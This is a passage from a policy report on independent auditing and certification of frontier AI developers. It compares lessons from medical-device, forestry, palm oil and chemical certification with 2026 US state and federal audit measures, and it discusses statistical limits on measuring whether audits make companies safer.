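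The international standard for bodies that certify management systems recognises a two-year cooling-off period as a safeguard before someone audits a client they have advised. An organisation that rates AI developers could apply the same rule to reviewers who have worked for one. Reviewers who still own shares in the company would also have to sell them or stay out of decisions about it.

A separate board can achieve little if its members also run the parent organisation, as the MSC shows. Its label licensing and fees are overseen by a five-member board, three of whom are also MSC trustees and a fourth its chief executive. An NGO that both campaigns and rates companies could instead move the rating into a separate organisation, with no shared directors and several years' funding paid in advance. The campaigners then couldn't punish the raters for a grade they thought too generous.

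Publishing dissents would cost almost nothing. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board can add dissents to its crash reports, and a rating panel could let its reviewers do the same, anonymously if necessary. At the MSC, this might have let WWF publish a checked version of its criticisms. Instead, an unreviewed draft reached the newspapers.

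## When law relies on private certifiers

A law can force a developer to give outsiders access to its files, which even a well-funded and fully independent NGO cannot do. Governments that pass such laws often leave the checking to private bodies. The European Union requires the maker of a high-risk medical device to get a private certifier's approval before selling it. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor. In Connecticut the check is voluntary, and a company that passes can present the result in court.

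Under any of these arrangements, someone has to approve the private certifiers and catch the bad ones. The arrangements also need a rule on who compensates victims when a certificate turns out to be wrong. After a European scandal over breast implants, that question stayed open for more than a decade.

### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

A company that wants to sell breast implants in the EU must first satisfy a notified body, a private certifier that a national authority has approved. The company can choose a notified body from any EU country and pays for the assessment. The notified body examines the product's design and the company's quality controls. If it approves them, the company may put the CE mark on the implants and sell them throughout the EU.

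The French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. TÜV Rheinland is a German company unconnected with TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam. PIP said its implants contained an approved medical-grade gel, but many contained a cheaper gel that PIP mixed itself from industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, always by appointment, and PIP staff hid evidence of the unapproved gel before the inspectors arrived. In those ten years TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, inspectors from the French medicines regulator found the gel in March 2010. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants, according to the usual estimate.

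The gel was within the scope of the approval, unlike the pillars at Rana Plaza, and detecting the fraud would not have required rare expertise. A company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved kind, the other 20 tonnes came from somewhere else. TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud because it looked only at what PIP chose to show.

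PIP collapsed, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud in 2013. Because the company had no money left, many women sued TÜV Rheinland, which replied that PIP had deceived it too.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 in damages from TÜV Rheinland, a notified body. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only when they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country's law to determine whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had reason for suspicion.

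French courts disagreed for years about whether the certifier TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest court reopened the case in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

Because the EU court's rule requires certifiers to investigate only once they have suspicious evidence, it perversely makes a certifier that examines very little safer in court than one that examines a lot and misses something. An AI auditor would benefit in the same way from agreeing to read only the documents a developer selects.

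### What the EU changed

In 2013 the European Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced visits, and teams from several countries began to assess the notified bodies jointly. The EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation, in force for most purposes since May 2021, requires a notified body to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of its devices. For the riskiest devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of approved material matches the number of finished products. This is the invoice test that would have exposed PIP. A lead auditor should normally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

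The reform raised the chance of detecting fraud, but manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body, so the certifier still has a reason to please them.

The EU's stricter rules for medical devices also created a shortage of certifiers, known as notified bodies. All of them had to qualify again, fewer did, and manufacturers had to wait for approval. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028, largely because notified bodies could not process the applications in time. Europe had dozens of experienced device certifiers when it tightened the rules, many more than the number of organisations that can now audit a frontier model. Lawmakers who want strict audits of AI developers will therefore probably have to pay to train auditors first, or accept a slow start.

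### Do voluntary schemes weaken support for a law?

Companies may adopt a modest scheme of their own to avoid a strict law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019) with survey experiments on voters, activists and government officials in environmental policy. Learning about a fairly modest voluntary programme made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

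The experiments measured what people said they wanted after reading about a programme, not whether legislatures passed fewer laws. Environmental rules are also older and more familiar than AI rules. Still, officials and activists, who know more about policy than most voters, responded in the same direction.

Whether an NGO should run a voluntary scheme then depends on the size of the effect. Let $p$ be the chance of a good law if there is no scheme, and $\delta$ the amount by which the scheme lowers that chance. If the law would be worth $B$ and the scheme is worth $b$ until a law replaces it, the scheme does more good than harm when

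$$(1 - p + \delta)\,b > \delta B$$

Suppose a law is worth 10 units of safety, the scheme is worth 2 if no law passes, and the chance of a law is 40%. Without the scheme, the expected benefit is 4. If the scheme lowers the chance of a law to 30%, the expected benefit is 4.4, so the scheme is worth having. If it lowers the chance to 20%, the expected benefit is 3.6, and the NGO would do better to spend its time campaigning. The break-even point is a drop of 15 percentage points.

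A voluntary scheme can also make a law more likely by showing that the law would work. Trade groups opposed the Illinois audit rule as premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Several years of voluntary audits would weaken that objection.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 resembles the case where the effect was strongest, since the signatories included the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Donald Trump promised the same day not to limit AI development and praised the companies' "self-policing". He had opposed state AI laws before the accord, so it is hard to say how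 much difference the accord made. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn its steps into laws over time.

NGOs can reduce the risk by describing a voluntary scheme as a stopgap and by naming the companies that have stayed out of it. They could also ask participants to support a matching law. Some developers might agree, since Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and Anthropic has published a proposal for compulsory independent evaluation.

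### The American measures of 2026

The measures differ most in who must approve the auditor and what happens to a developer that does badly.

| Measure | Who approves the auditor | Who picks and pays | What is audited | What is published | Penalty or legal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | No licence; auditor must have proven competence | Developer | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
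| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws; 2028 and 2029) | A state agency registers auditors and designates some as IVOs | Developer, if it wants an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | Criteria for IVOs; information about registered auditors | Audit counts as evidence in lawsuits; bad auditors can lose their registration |
| Connecticut pilot (from October 2027) | Consumer protection commissioner, up to five IVOs | Developer, if it takes part | Whether a model keeps particular risks to an approved level | Participation must be transparent to the public | Result can be used in some injury lawsuits |
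| Virginia HB 797 (study) | Undecided; possibly a state agency | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None yet |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (pending) | No licence; independence rules | Developer | Compliance with its own framework | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (pending) | Commerce Department licenses IVOs | Developer | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
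| White House accord (voluntary) | Nobody | Company | Whether internal controls work | No public report specified; a board committee reviews the findings | None; "morally binding" |

Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. The duty covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains each failure. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

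The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this check on a developer's own promises relatively modest, and points out that auditors can't verify promises as vague as "we may also solicit external expert input". New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but the final law omitted it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September as Chapter 179, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the legislative record, although AI Frontiers had reported that the bill failed. The bill did lose its best-known provision. Under an early version, a developer whose model held a private body's certificate would have been presumed in an injury lawsuit to have taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, treats an audit that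 follows a standard identified under the law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. No developer has to hire an IVO, and an IVO may charge the developers it assesses market rates, provided its pay does not depend on the result.

Lawmakers also dropped a planned commission that would have written a minimum standard and a more demanding one. The commission would have had seven members, including one for civil society and one for workers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June draft. An existing state agency now has until January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs.

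A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029, after which nobody may sell or carry out the audits it covers without registering. Summaries of successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that the rules on auditors working for companies they audit became weaker. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the summary of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit.

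Connecticut lets each IVO propose what counts as an acceptable risk. Applicants must define an acceptable level of risk for each harm they cover, choose measurable targets and explain how they will check them (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A company can use its verification as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but only for the harm the IVO checked. It loses that right if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored required repairs. The evidence is never admissible in a case that the attorney general or a state agency brings. Fathom describes the programme as voluntary.

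Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study the question. Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill there in early 2027 if the study goes as planned (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in July, is the most detailed of these proposals. It has not become law. Its larger tier covers developers that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO, which would follow this cycle:

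1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems.
3. The IVO has seven days to state, over a signature, whether those fixes are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department the IVO's opinion and publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

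If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Several provisions would address problems METR had in its assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer would have to give the IVO access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, including for models used only inside the company. The IVO would have to report any important limits on its access. Officials could see the unredacted report, and the Commerce Department could review redactions that seemed too broad. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce the IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

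The test the IVO would apply is weaker than it sounds. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model brought benefits of $1 billion a year, it could carry a 2% yearly chance of causing a $50 billion disaster before the expected damage matched the benefits. A popular model would probably bring much larger benefits, so an IVO that took the test literally could approve a very dangerous model.

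The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Under that rule, the women who sued TÜV Rheinland for negligence would have lost. Immunity has a reasonable purpose, since a small organisation may refuse to assess a model if one mistake could bankrupt it. But it also reduces what an auditor stands to lose by issuing a false report. In the earlier example, an auditor who stood to lose $1 million was better off being honest once the chance of discovery passed 7.6%. If $600,000 of that loss was damages and a law abolished them, the chance would have to pass 19%.

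An IVO could still lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended adequate repairs. This would give IVOs a reason to look for faults. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, making the serious ones harder for officials to find.

The bill also has a gap in which developers it covers. Like the Illinois law, it defines a frontier model by the $10^{26}$ threshold, and it lets the Commerce Department raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some of the strongest models could fall outside the rules.

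### The case for licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed a system she calls regulatory markets. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete on price and method. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licences of those that fail. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has proposed a similar arrangement that he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom turned it into model legislation.

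According to AI Frontiers, supporters argue that legislators and agencies know less about frontier models than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules go out of date quickly. The EU's experience gives this some support, since the EU took seven years after the discovery of PIP's fraud to adopt its new device regulation. A private verifier could change its tests within weeks of learning about a new kind of attack. Private verifiers can also pay more than a government agency, which matters when developers compete for the same few experts.

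Licensing would give NGOs leverage that voluntary certification rarely does, because a developer could change its verifier but would still need one. A licensed verifier could also report failures to officials with the power to act on them.

### Objections

Licensing sets a minimum standard for IVOs, but developers that choose and pay their own IVO would still have reason to prefer the most lenient one that meets it.

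IVOs in Connecticut could differ in how they define safety as well as in how carefully they check for it. Suppose one IVO approves a model if attackers get past its safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts, and another sets the limit at 5%. If the state approves both IVOs, a developer whose safeguards fail in 3% of attempts will hire the second. The commissioner can prevent this by refusing the laxer definition, but that requires the technical judgement that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

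Regulatory markets also depend on the government noticing when a private verifier does a bad job. It can do so for common harms but not for catastrophes. If a careless verifier's clients run a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careful verifier's clients run a 0.1% chance, then after five years there is a 95% chance that the careless verifier's clients have had no catastrophe, compared with 99.5% for the careful one's. A government that judged verifiers by results would probably renew both licences.

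The agency could judge certifiers' methods instead, but those are also hard to assess. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), building tests that reliably measure what assessors intend remains notoriously difficult. The agency would need staff who could run the tests themselves, or at least tell good tests from bad ones.

### Which tests should a government run itself?

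In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide who should audit advanced AI. They found that the right split between public and private auditors depends on the industry's level of risk, the sensitivity of the information, and the cost of verifying a company's claims, all of which are high for frontier AI.

They therefore recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could run tests that use a model only from the outside. They could also audit governance and security, which other industries already know how to do. Public bodies would need extensive access and, in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States, possibly hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety.

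This judgement rests on case studies and doesn't prove that public auditors would have found more faults. Governments have their own conflicts of interest, since they want their AI industries to succeed and may want to use the models for military purposes. The argument about secrecy is stronger, because an official can hold a security clearance and go to prison for a leak, while a small NGO that kept instructions for a biological weapon on its computers would be an attractive target for thieves.

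None of the American measures follows the recommendation fully. The FRONTIER Act comes closest because the Commerce Department could demand an extra assessment or read an unredacted one, but an IVO would still run the tests.

### What remains for NGOs

An NGO can seek a licence. California's definition of an AI auditor includes non-profits, and the FRONTIER Act would require applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry, which an organisation that takes no money from developers could do more easily than a consulting firm. But if each six-monthly report cost $1 million, as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit, an NGO that refused fees would have to raise $2 million a year for every developer it verified. It would also have to keep most of what it learned confidential, which is awkward for a campaigning organisation.

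Smaller technical groups could work as subcontractors. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could hire a specialist organisation to run only the biological weapons tests, for instance. The specialist would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, but the IVO would remain responsible for the report.

NGOs can also help to write the standards. California's agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it must consult civil society groups only "as appropriate". An NGO without technical staff may therefore be left out of the working groups. It can still publish a detailed standard, since the agency must consider existing ones, including those from independent experts. Few such standards exist, so a good draft published before 2028 could have more influence than a seat in a working group.

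Few organisations yet monitor the verifiers, though doing so requires neither a licence nor a developer's consent. California's IVOs must report changes in their funding each year, and published audit reports in Illinois will show how many faults each auditor found. If one auditor reports fewer faults per audit than another, it may be more lenient, or its clients may be safer. An NGO could learn more by following developers that change auditors, much as Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory. If the number of faults drops each time a developer moves to a particular auditor, regulators should find out why.

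Reports that the Commerce Department received under the FRONTIER Act would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so watchdogs would see only the redacted versions that developers publish. Anthropic's proposal is better on this point. The text quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have the evaluator publish its own review, say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, and remain free to criticise the developer's conduct. NGOs could ask Congress to write these provisions into the bill.

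An organisation can't credibly be both a verifier and a watchdog, because as a watchdog it would be judging competing verifiers. Most NGOs are better suited to being watchdogs, since few have the staff to test a frontier model but many can read a report closely.

Complaints are the cheapest option. Surgeons' reports of ruptured implants helped expose PIP after its certifier had found nothing in eight visits. Any individual will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through California's register, and the agency can investigate, strike the auditor off or refer the case to the attorney general. Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public could report safety incidents confidentially, but officials would be required to review only developers' reports. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the audit law in court, so an NGO that finds a sham audit has to persuade that office to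 bring the case.

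## Measured effects on safety, workers and the environment

NGOs that run certification schemes, and governments that write them into law, expect certification to make firms behave better. Researchers have tested this with satellite images of forests, surveys of farmers and pollution records from chemical plants. The main difficulty is working out what certified firms would have done without a certificate.

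### Why certified firms look better

Suppose a region has 200 forests of equal size, each with a different owner. Half the owners are careful and lose 1% of their trees a year, and the other half are careless and lose 5%. Careful owners can get a certificate with little effort, so 80 of them do, along with 20 careless owners who get past the auditor. Nobody changes how they log.

The certified forests now lose an average of 1.8% of their trees a year and the uncertified ones 4.2%. The whole gap existed before any forest was certified, so it is a selection effect and certification has not saved any trees. The scheme could still truthfully advertise that certified forests lose trees at less than half the rate of uncertified ones.

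Researchers can try to remove this bias by matching each certified forest with an uncertified one that was similar beforehand, for example in slope, distance from a city and nearby population. If they could also match careful owners with each other, they would find no effect where certification itself had none. But satellites don't record owners' attitudes, so matching removes only measured differences.

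Another way is to compare changes over time instead of levels. Suppose timber prices fall and every forest's yearly loss drops by half a percentage point, to 1.3% for the certified group and 3.7% for the rest. A scheme that looked only at its own members would take credit for the drop. Subtracting the change in the uncertified group gives the right answer:

$$(1.3 - 1.8) - (3.7 - 4.2) = 0$$

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes every fixed difference between the groups, including the owners' attitudes. It works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without certification. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, but not whether they would have stayed parallel. The Gujarat experiment did not need this assumption because it assigned plants to the new audit rules at random, whereas participants in certification schemes choose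 to apply.

### Forests

Romero, Sills and colleagues argued that, after more than 20 years, FSC certification of tropical forests was due for a rigorous evaluation that ruled out rival explanations. The two best-known attempts at such an evaluation produced conflicting results.

Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, found benefits in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. They used satellite images and a government census of village leaders to compare 67 villages that overlapped FSC-certified logging concessions with 33 similar villages on ordinary concessions. Most of the certificates dated from about 2006, so they tested whether trends changed more in the FSC group between 2000–2006 and 2006–2008.

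Compared with the matched villages, forest cover in the certified villages did about 5 percentage points better, air pollution fell by 31%, respiratory infections by 32% and reliance on firewood by 33%. Certification had no detectable effect on the number of fires, and the area of forest with gaps grew by about 4 square kilometres per village, probably because of selective logging.

The forest result is less certain than it looks from the headline figure, because the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of 10.7. All 67 villages belonged to only four concessions, so one unusually good company could account for many of them. The health and pollution figures come from what village leaders told the census. One of the three researchers worked for WWF, which supports FSC.

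The formula behind the forest result is also questionable. Miteva and colleagues subtracted each village's forest loss in 2006–08 from its loss in 2000–06, although the first period covers two years and the second covers six. If a certified village steadily lost 3 points of forest cover a year and its match lost 2, the certified village would score 18 − 6 = 12 and its match 12 − 4 = 8. Certification would appear to have saved 4 points although neither village's rate of loss had changed. In the raw data, forest on certified concessions recovered faster after 2006, which is better evidence of a real effect.

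In *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (2015), Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter found no reliable effect of FSC certification on deforestation in Mexico. They followed 3,010 forests from 2001 to 2012, 64 of which were certified at some point. They compared each forest with itself over time and, in some versions, kept only the uncertified forests that most resembled the certified ones. They also looked separately at the north and south of the country, at forests where loggers pick out individual trees, and at each year before and after certification. None of these comparisons showed a reliable effect, and most estimates pointed towards slightly more clearing in certified forests. The published version (2018) reached the same conclusion.

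Certification may still have helped. The forests in the sample lost only about 0.12% of their area a year, so there was little clearing to prevent. In the matched comparison of selectively logged forests, the margin of error runs from a cut in clearing of about 60% to a rise of about 85%. The satellite data also showed only cleared land, and certification might have helped mainly by reducing damage to forests left standing.

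The Mexican study also shows how a selection effect arises. Promoters of FSC in Mexico at first concentrated on forests that were already well managed and avoided those with serious illegal logging. Certified forests also tended to have fewer people nearby and be further from cities, and both usually mean less clearing with or without certification.

One pattern in the Mexican data resembles the staged compliance of factory managers. Estimated clearing jumped in the fourth year after certification and fell sharply in the fifth, just before the audit for a new certificate. Blackman and colleagues suggest that forest managers might have cleared land early so that auditors would see little clearing that year. The pattern could also be due to chance.

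They also reviewed six earlier or simultaneous studies that tried to control for selection, in Sweden, Peru, Cameroon, Honduras, Brazil and Indonesia. Only the Indonesian study, by Miteva and colleagues, found that certification reduced deforestation, while the other five found little or no environmental benefit. Studies without such controls generally reported more favorable results.

### Palm oil

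Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, studied 2,331 plantations from 2001 to 2015. They matched RSPO-certified plantations with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. Certification cut the rate of deforestation by a third, from an estimated 9.8% of the remaining forest a year to 6.6%.

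Certification saved a small amount of forest, about 21 square kilometres. In 2000, forest covered 12% of the area of plantations that later obtained certificates and 36% of the area of the others. By 2015, the certified plantations had lost 84% of that forest and the uncertified ones had lost 38%. Around 97% of the deforestation on certified plantations happened before their owners started the certification process.

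By a rough calculation, the certified plantations would have kept about 280 more square kilometres of forest if the same one-third cut in the yearly rate of deforestation had applied from 2000, but RSPO certified them too late for that. Its rules may have encouraged growers to clear land early, because from 2010 it penalised those who developed new land without first assessing its conservation value.

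RSPO certification had no detectable effect on the clearing of forested peatland. A simple comparison suggested that it reduced fires, but Carlson and colleagues rejected that result because fire trends in certified and uncertified plantations had already differed before certification. The study's main result disappeared when the researchers counted land with thinner tree cover as forest.

### Farm incomes and wages

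*The effectiveness of agricultural certification in developing countries* (Oya, Schaefer and Skalidou, 2018) combines the results of 43 quantitative studies of schemes such as Fairtrade, Rainforest Alliance and GlobalG.A.P., a standard for farms that supply supermarkets. All 43 studies tried to control for selection, and the review uses 136 qualitative studies to explain the results.

The table gives effects in standard deviations. If farmers' yearly incomes from a crop have a standard deviation of $500, an effect of 0.22 is worth $110.

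| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price received | 4 | +0.28 | Yes |
| Income from the certified crop | 10 | +0.22 | Yes |
| Total household income | 8 | +0.13 | No |
| Yield per hectare | 5 | –0.42 | No |
| School attendance | 5 | +0.12 | Barely |
| Wages of hired workers | 8 | –0.26 | Yes, but only because of one research team |

Farmers therefore earned more from the certified crop, but their households did not clearly become richer. One reason is that the crop often provides only part of a family's income. If coffee provides 30% of that income and certification raises earnings from coffee by 10%, the family gains 3%. It can easily lose this gain if the extra weeding, paperwork and meetings take time away from paid work elsewhere. Many farmers also sell only a fraction of their certified crop on certified terms, as the Central American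 coffee cooperatives did.

The finding on wages is the weakest in the table. Four of the eight studies came from the same research team, and without them the effect could be zero. Even so, no study found a statistically significant rise in wages. Schemes often ask employers to do little more than follow national law, and they seldom apply their labour rules to people hired by small farmers. Only about a quarter of the studies in the review looked at workers.

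GlobalG.A.P. had the clearest effect on crop income, at +0.45. Fairtrade's effect was +0.11, which could be chance. Oya and colleagues suggest that training in better farming, combined with access to markets that pay more, works better than a price rule alone. But GlobalG.A.P. farms often grow fruit and vegetables for export, which earn more than coffee or cocoa, so the crop may explain part of the difference. The reviewers also judged that only one of the ten studies on crop income had a low risk of bias.

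### Chemicals

The American chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed, partly because of the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not say by how much. Members assessed themselves, nobody checked the results, and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

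King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register to which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they calculated how far each plant's releases were above or below the normal level for a plant of its size and type.

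Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same line of business. This reverses the usual selection effect and resembles what happened with TRUSTe's privacy seal. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves over time, the difference was no longer reliable. None of their tests found that membership had sped up improvement.

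Other researchers disagree about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, list this among the studies that found an improvement. Companies that choose to join may differ from those that don't, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the pressure that pollution regulators put on each company to estimate the effect of joining. This pressure made companies more likely to join but, they assumed, did not affect accidents in other ways. The assumption is debatable, because a company under pressure from regulators might also repair its valves, which could prevent accidents whether or not it joined.

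Companies benefited from the programme more clearly than their neighbours did. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies in the industry after the industry formed its self-regulatory body.

The association then reformed the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members also had to obtain outside certification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

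Two studies found no measurable gain from adding outside certification to voluntary programs, although it should have fixed their most obvious weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

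One possible explanation is that the auditors checked management systems rather than emissions, as ISO 14001 auditors do. Another is that Responsible Care also improved companies outside it, for instance because members advised their suppliers, and a comparison of members with non-members would miss that gain. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, but he mainly credited public pressure and more efficient production.

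### What goes with measurable gains

Certification had larger effects where firms still had something to change. In the palm oil study, certification cut deforestation by 40% in Kalimantan, where forest had covered 19% of the certified plantations' area in 2000. The study found no reliable effect in Sumatra, where forest had covered 5%. In Gujarat, too, the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. But the firms with the most to change also have the most reason not to apply for a voluntary certificate.

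It also helps if the rules cover the result people care about. Farm schemes that set prices or opened up better markets raised what farmers received, but those that only repeated national labour law did not raise wages. RSPO's rules during the study years allowed some planting on peat, and clearing of peatland forest did not measurably fall.

Outside checks seem to need consequences to be effective. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the Bangladesh Accord's brands could stop buying from a factory that failed to make repairs. Responsible Care added outside auditors, but its members' customers had no similar duty to stop buying from them. King lists impartial checks, along with pressure from NGOs or the threat of government regulation, among the features that effective programmes share.

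These patterns come from a few schemes in very different industries, so none of them is certain. An AI scheme could have all three features and still fail for a reason that never arose with palm oil.

### Why nine developers are too few

The studies of forests and chemicals compared certified sites with hundreds or thousands of uncertified ones. The AI Safety Index already grades nine AI developers, nearly all the leading ones, so few leading developers are left for comparison. Most of the nine also face new laws in Europe or the United States that arrived at about the same time as the outside audits, so a developer that improves after an audit might have improved because of the law.

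Selection is also a problem. Anthropic had come first in every edition of the Index before it invited METR to work inside its offices. If Anthropic has fewer accidents than its competitors over the next few years, supporters of such access will be tempted to credit METR, even though Anthropic may already have been more careful. The scheme in the first example could take credit for its careful owners in the same way.

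Random assignment would remove the selection effect, but with so few companies only a very large difference would be convincing. Suppose four of the nine developers, chosen by lottery, accepted a full audit, and an NGO later scored all nine. Comparing each audited developer with each unaudited one gives 20 pairs. Across the 126 possible draws of four companies from nine, the audited developers would score higher by chance alone in 18 or more pairs about 3% of the time, and in 17 or more almost 6% of the time. They would therefore have to score higher in at least 18 pairs to meet the usual 5% standard. An audit that made a company moderately safer would probably fail this test.

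Researchers have methods for studying a small number of certified cases. Rana and Sills (2017), in *Does certification change the trajectory of tree cover in working forests*, compared each of ten certified forests in three countries with a weighted average of uncertified forests, known as a synthetic control. But this method requires uncertified cases that certification has not influenced. AI developers hire each other's staff and copy each other's policies, so an unaudited company may change because its competitor had an audit.

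The Illinois audit law might eventually provide a comparison group, because from 2028 it will cover only developers above certain thresholds of revenue and computing power. Smaller developers could show what happens without a compulsory audit, but they would be a poor match because they also tend to have weaker models and fewer safety staff.

A better approach is to compare parts of a company. If a developer runs 40 internal AI tools, auditors could examine 20 chosen at random, and a second team could later look for security faults in all 40. This would measure the effect of audits much more clearly than comparing nine companies, but only for routine faults. It would not show whether the company would hold back a profitable model that it had found to be dangerous in its own tests.

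### How long a clean record would take

The harms that worry people most are also too rare to count. Suppose each developer has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and the years and companies are independent. The probability of seeing no catastrophe in $n$ firm-years (one firm-year is one company operating for one year) is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the risk is below $p$, we need enough quiet years that such a record would be at most 5% likely if the risk were as high as $p$:

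$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about –3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the yearly risk is below 1%, $n$ has to be about 300 firm-years, or 33 years with nine developers. To show that it is below 0.1% would take 333 years.

By the same rule, three years without an incident at nine companies (27 firm-years) rule out only yearly risks above about 10.5% per company. A short clean record is therefore very weak evidence that a company is safe or that its auditor deserves credit.

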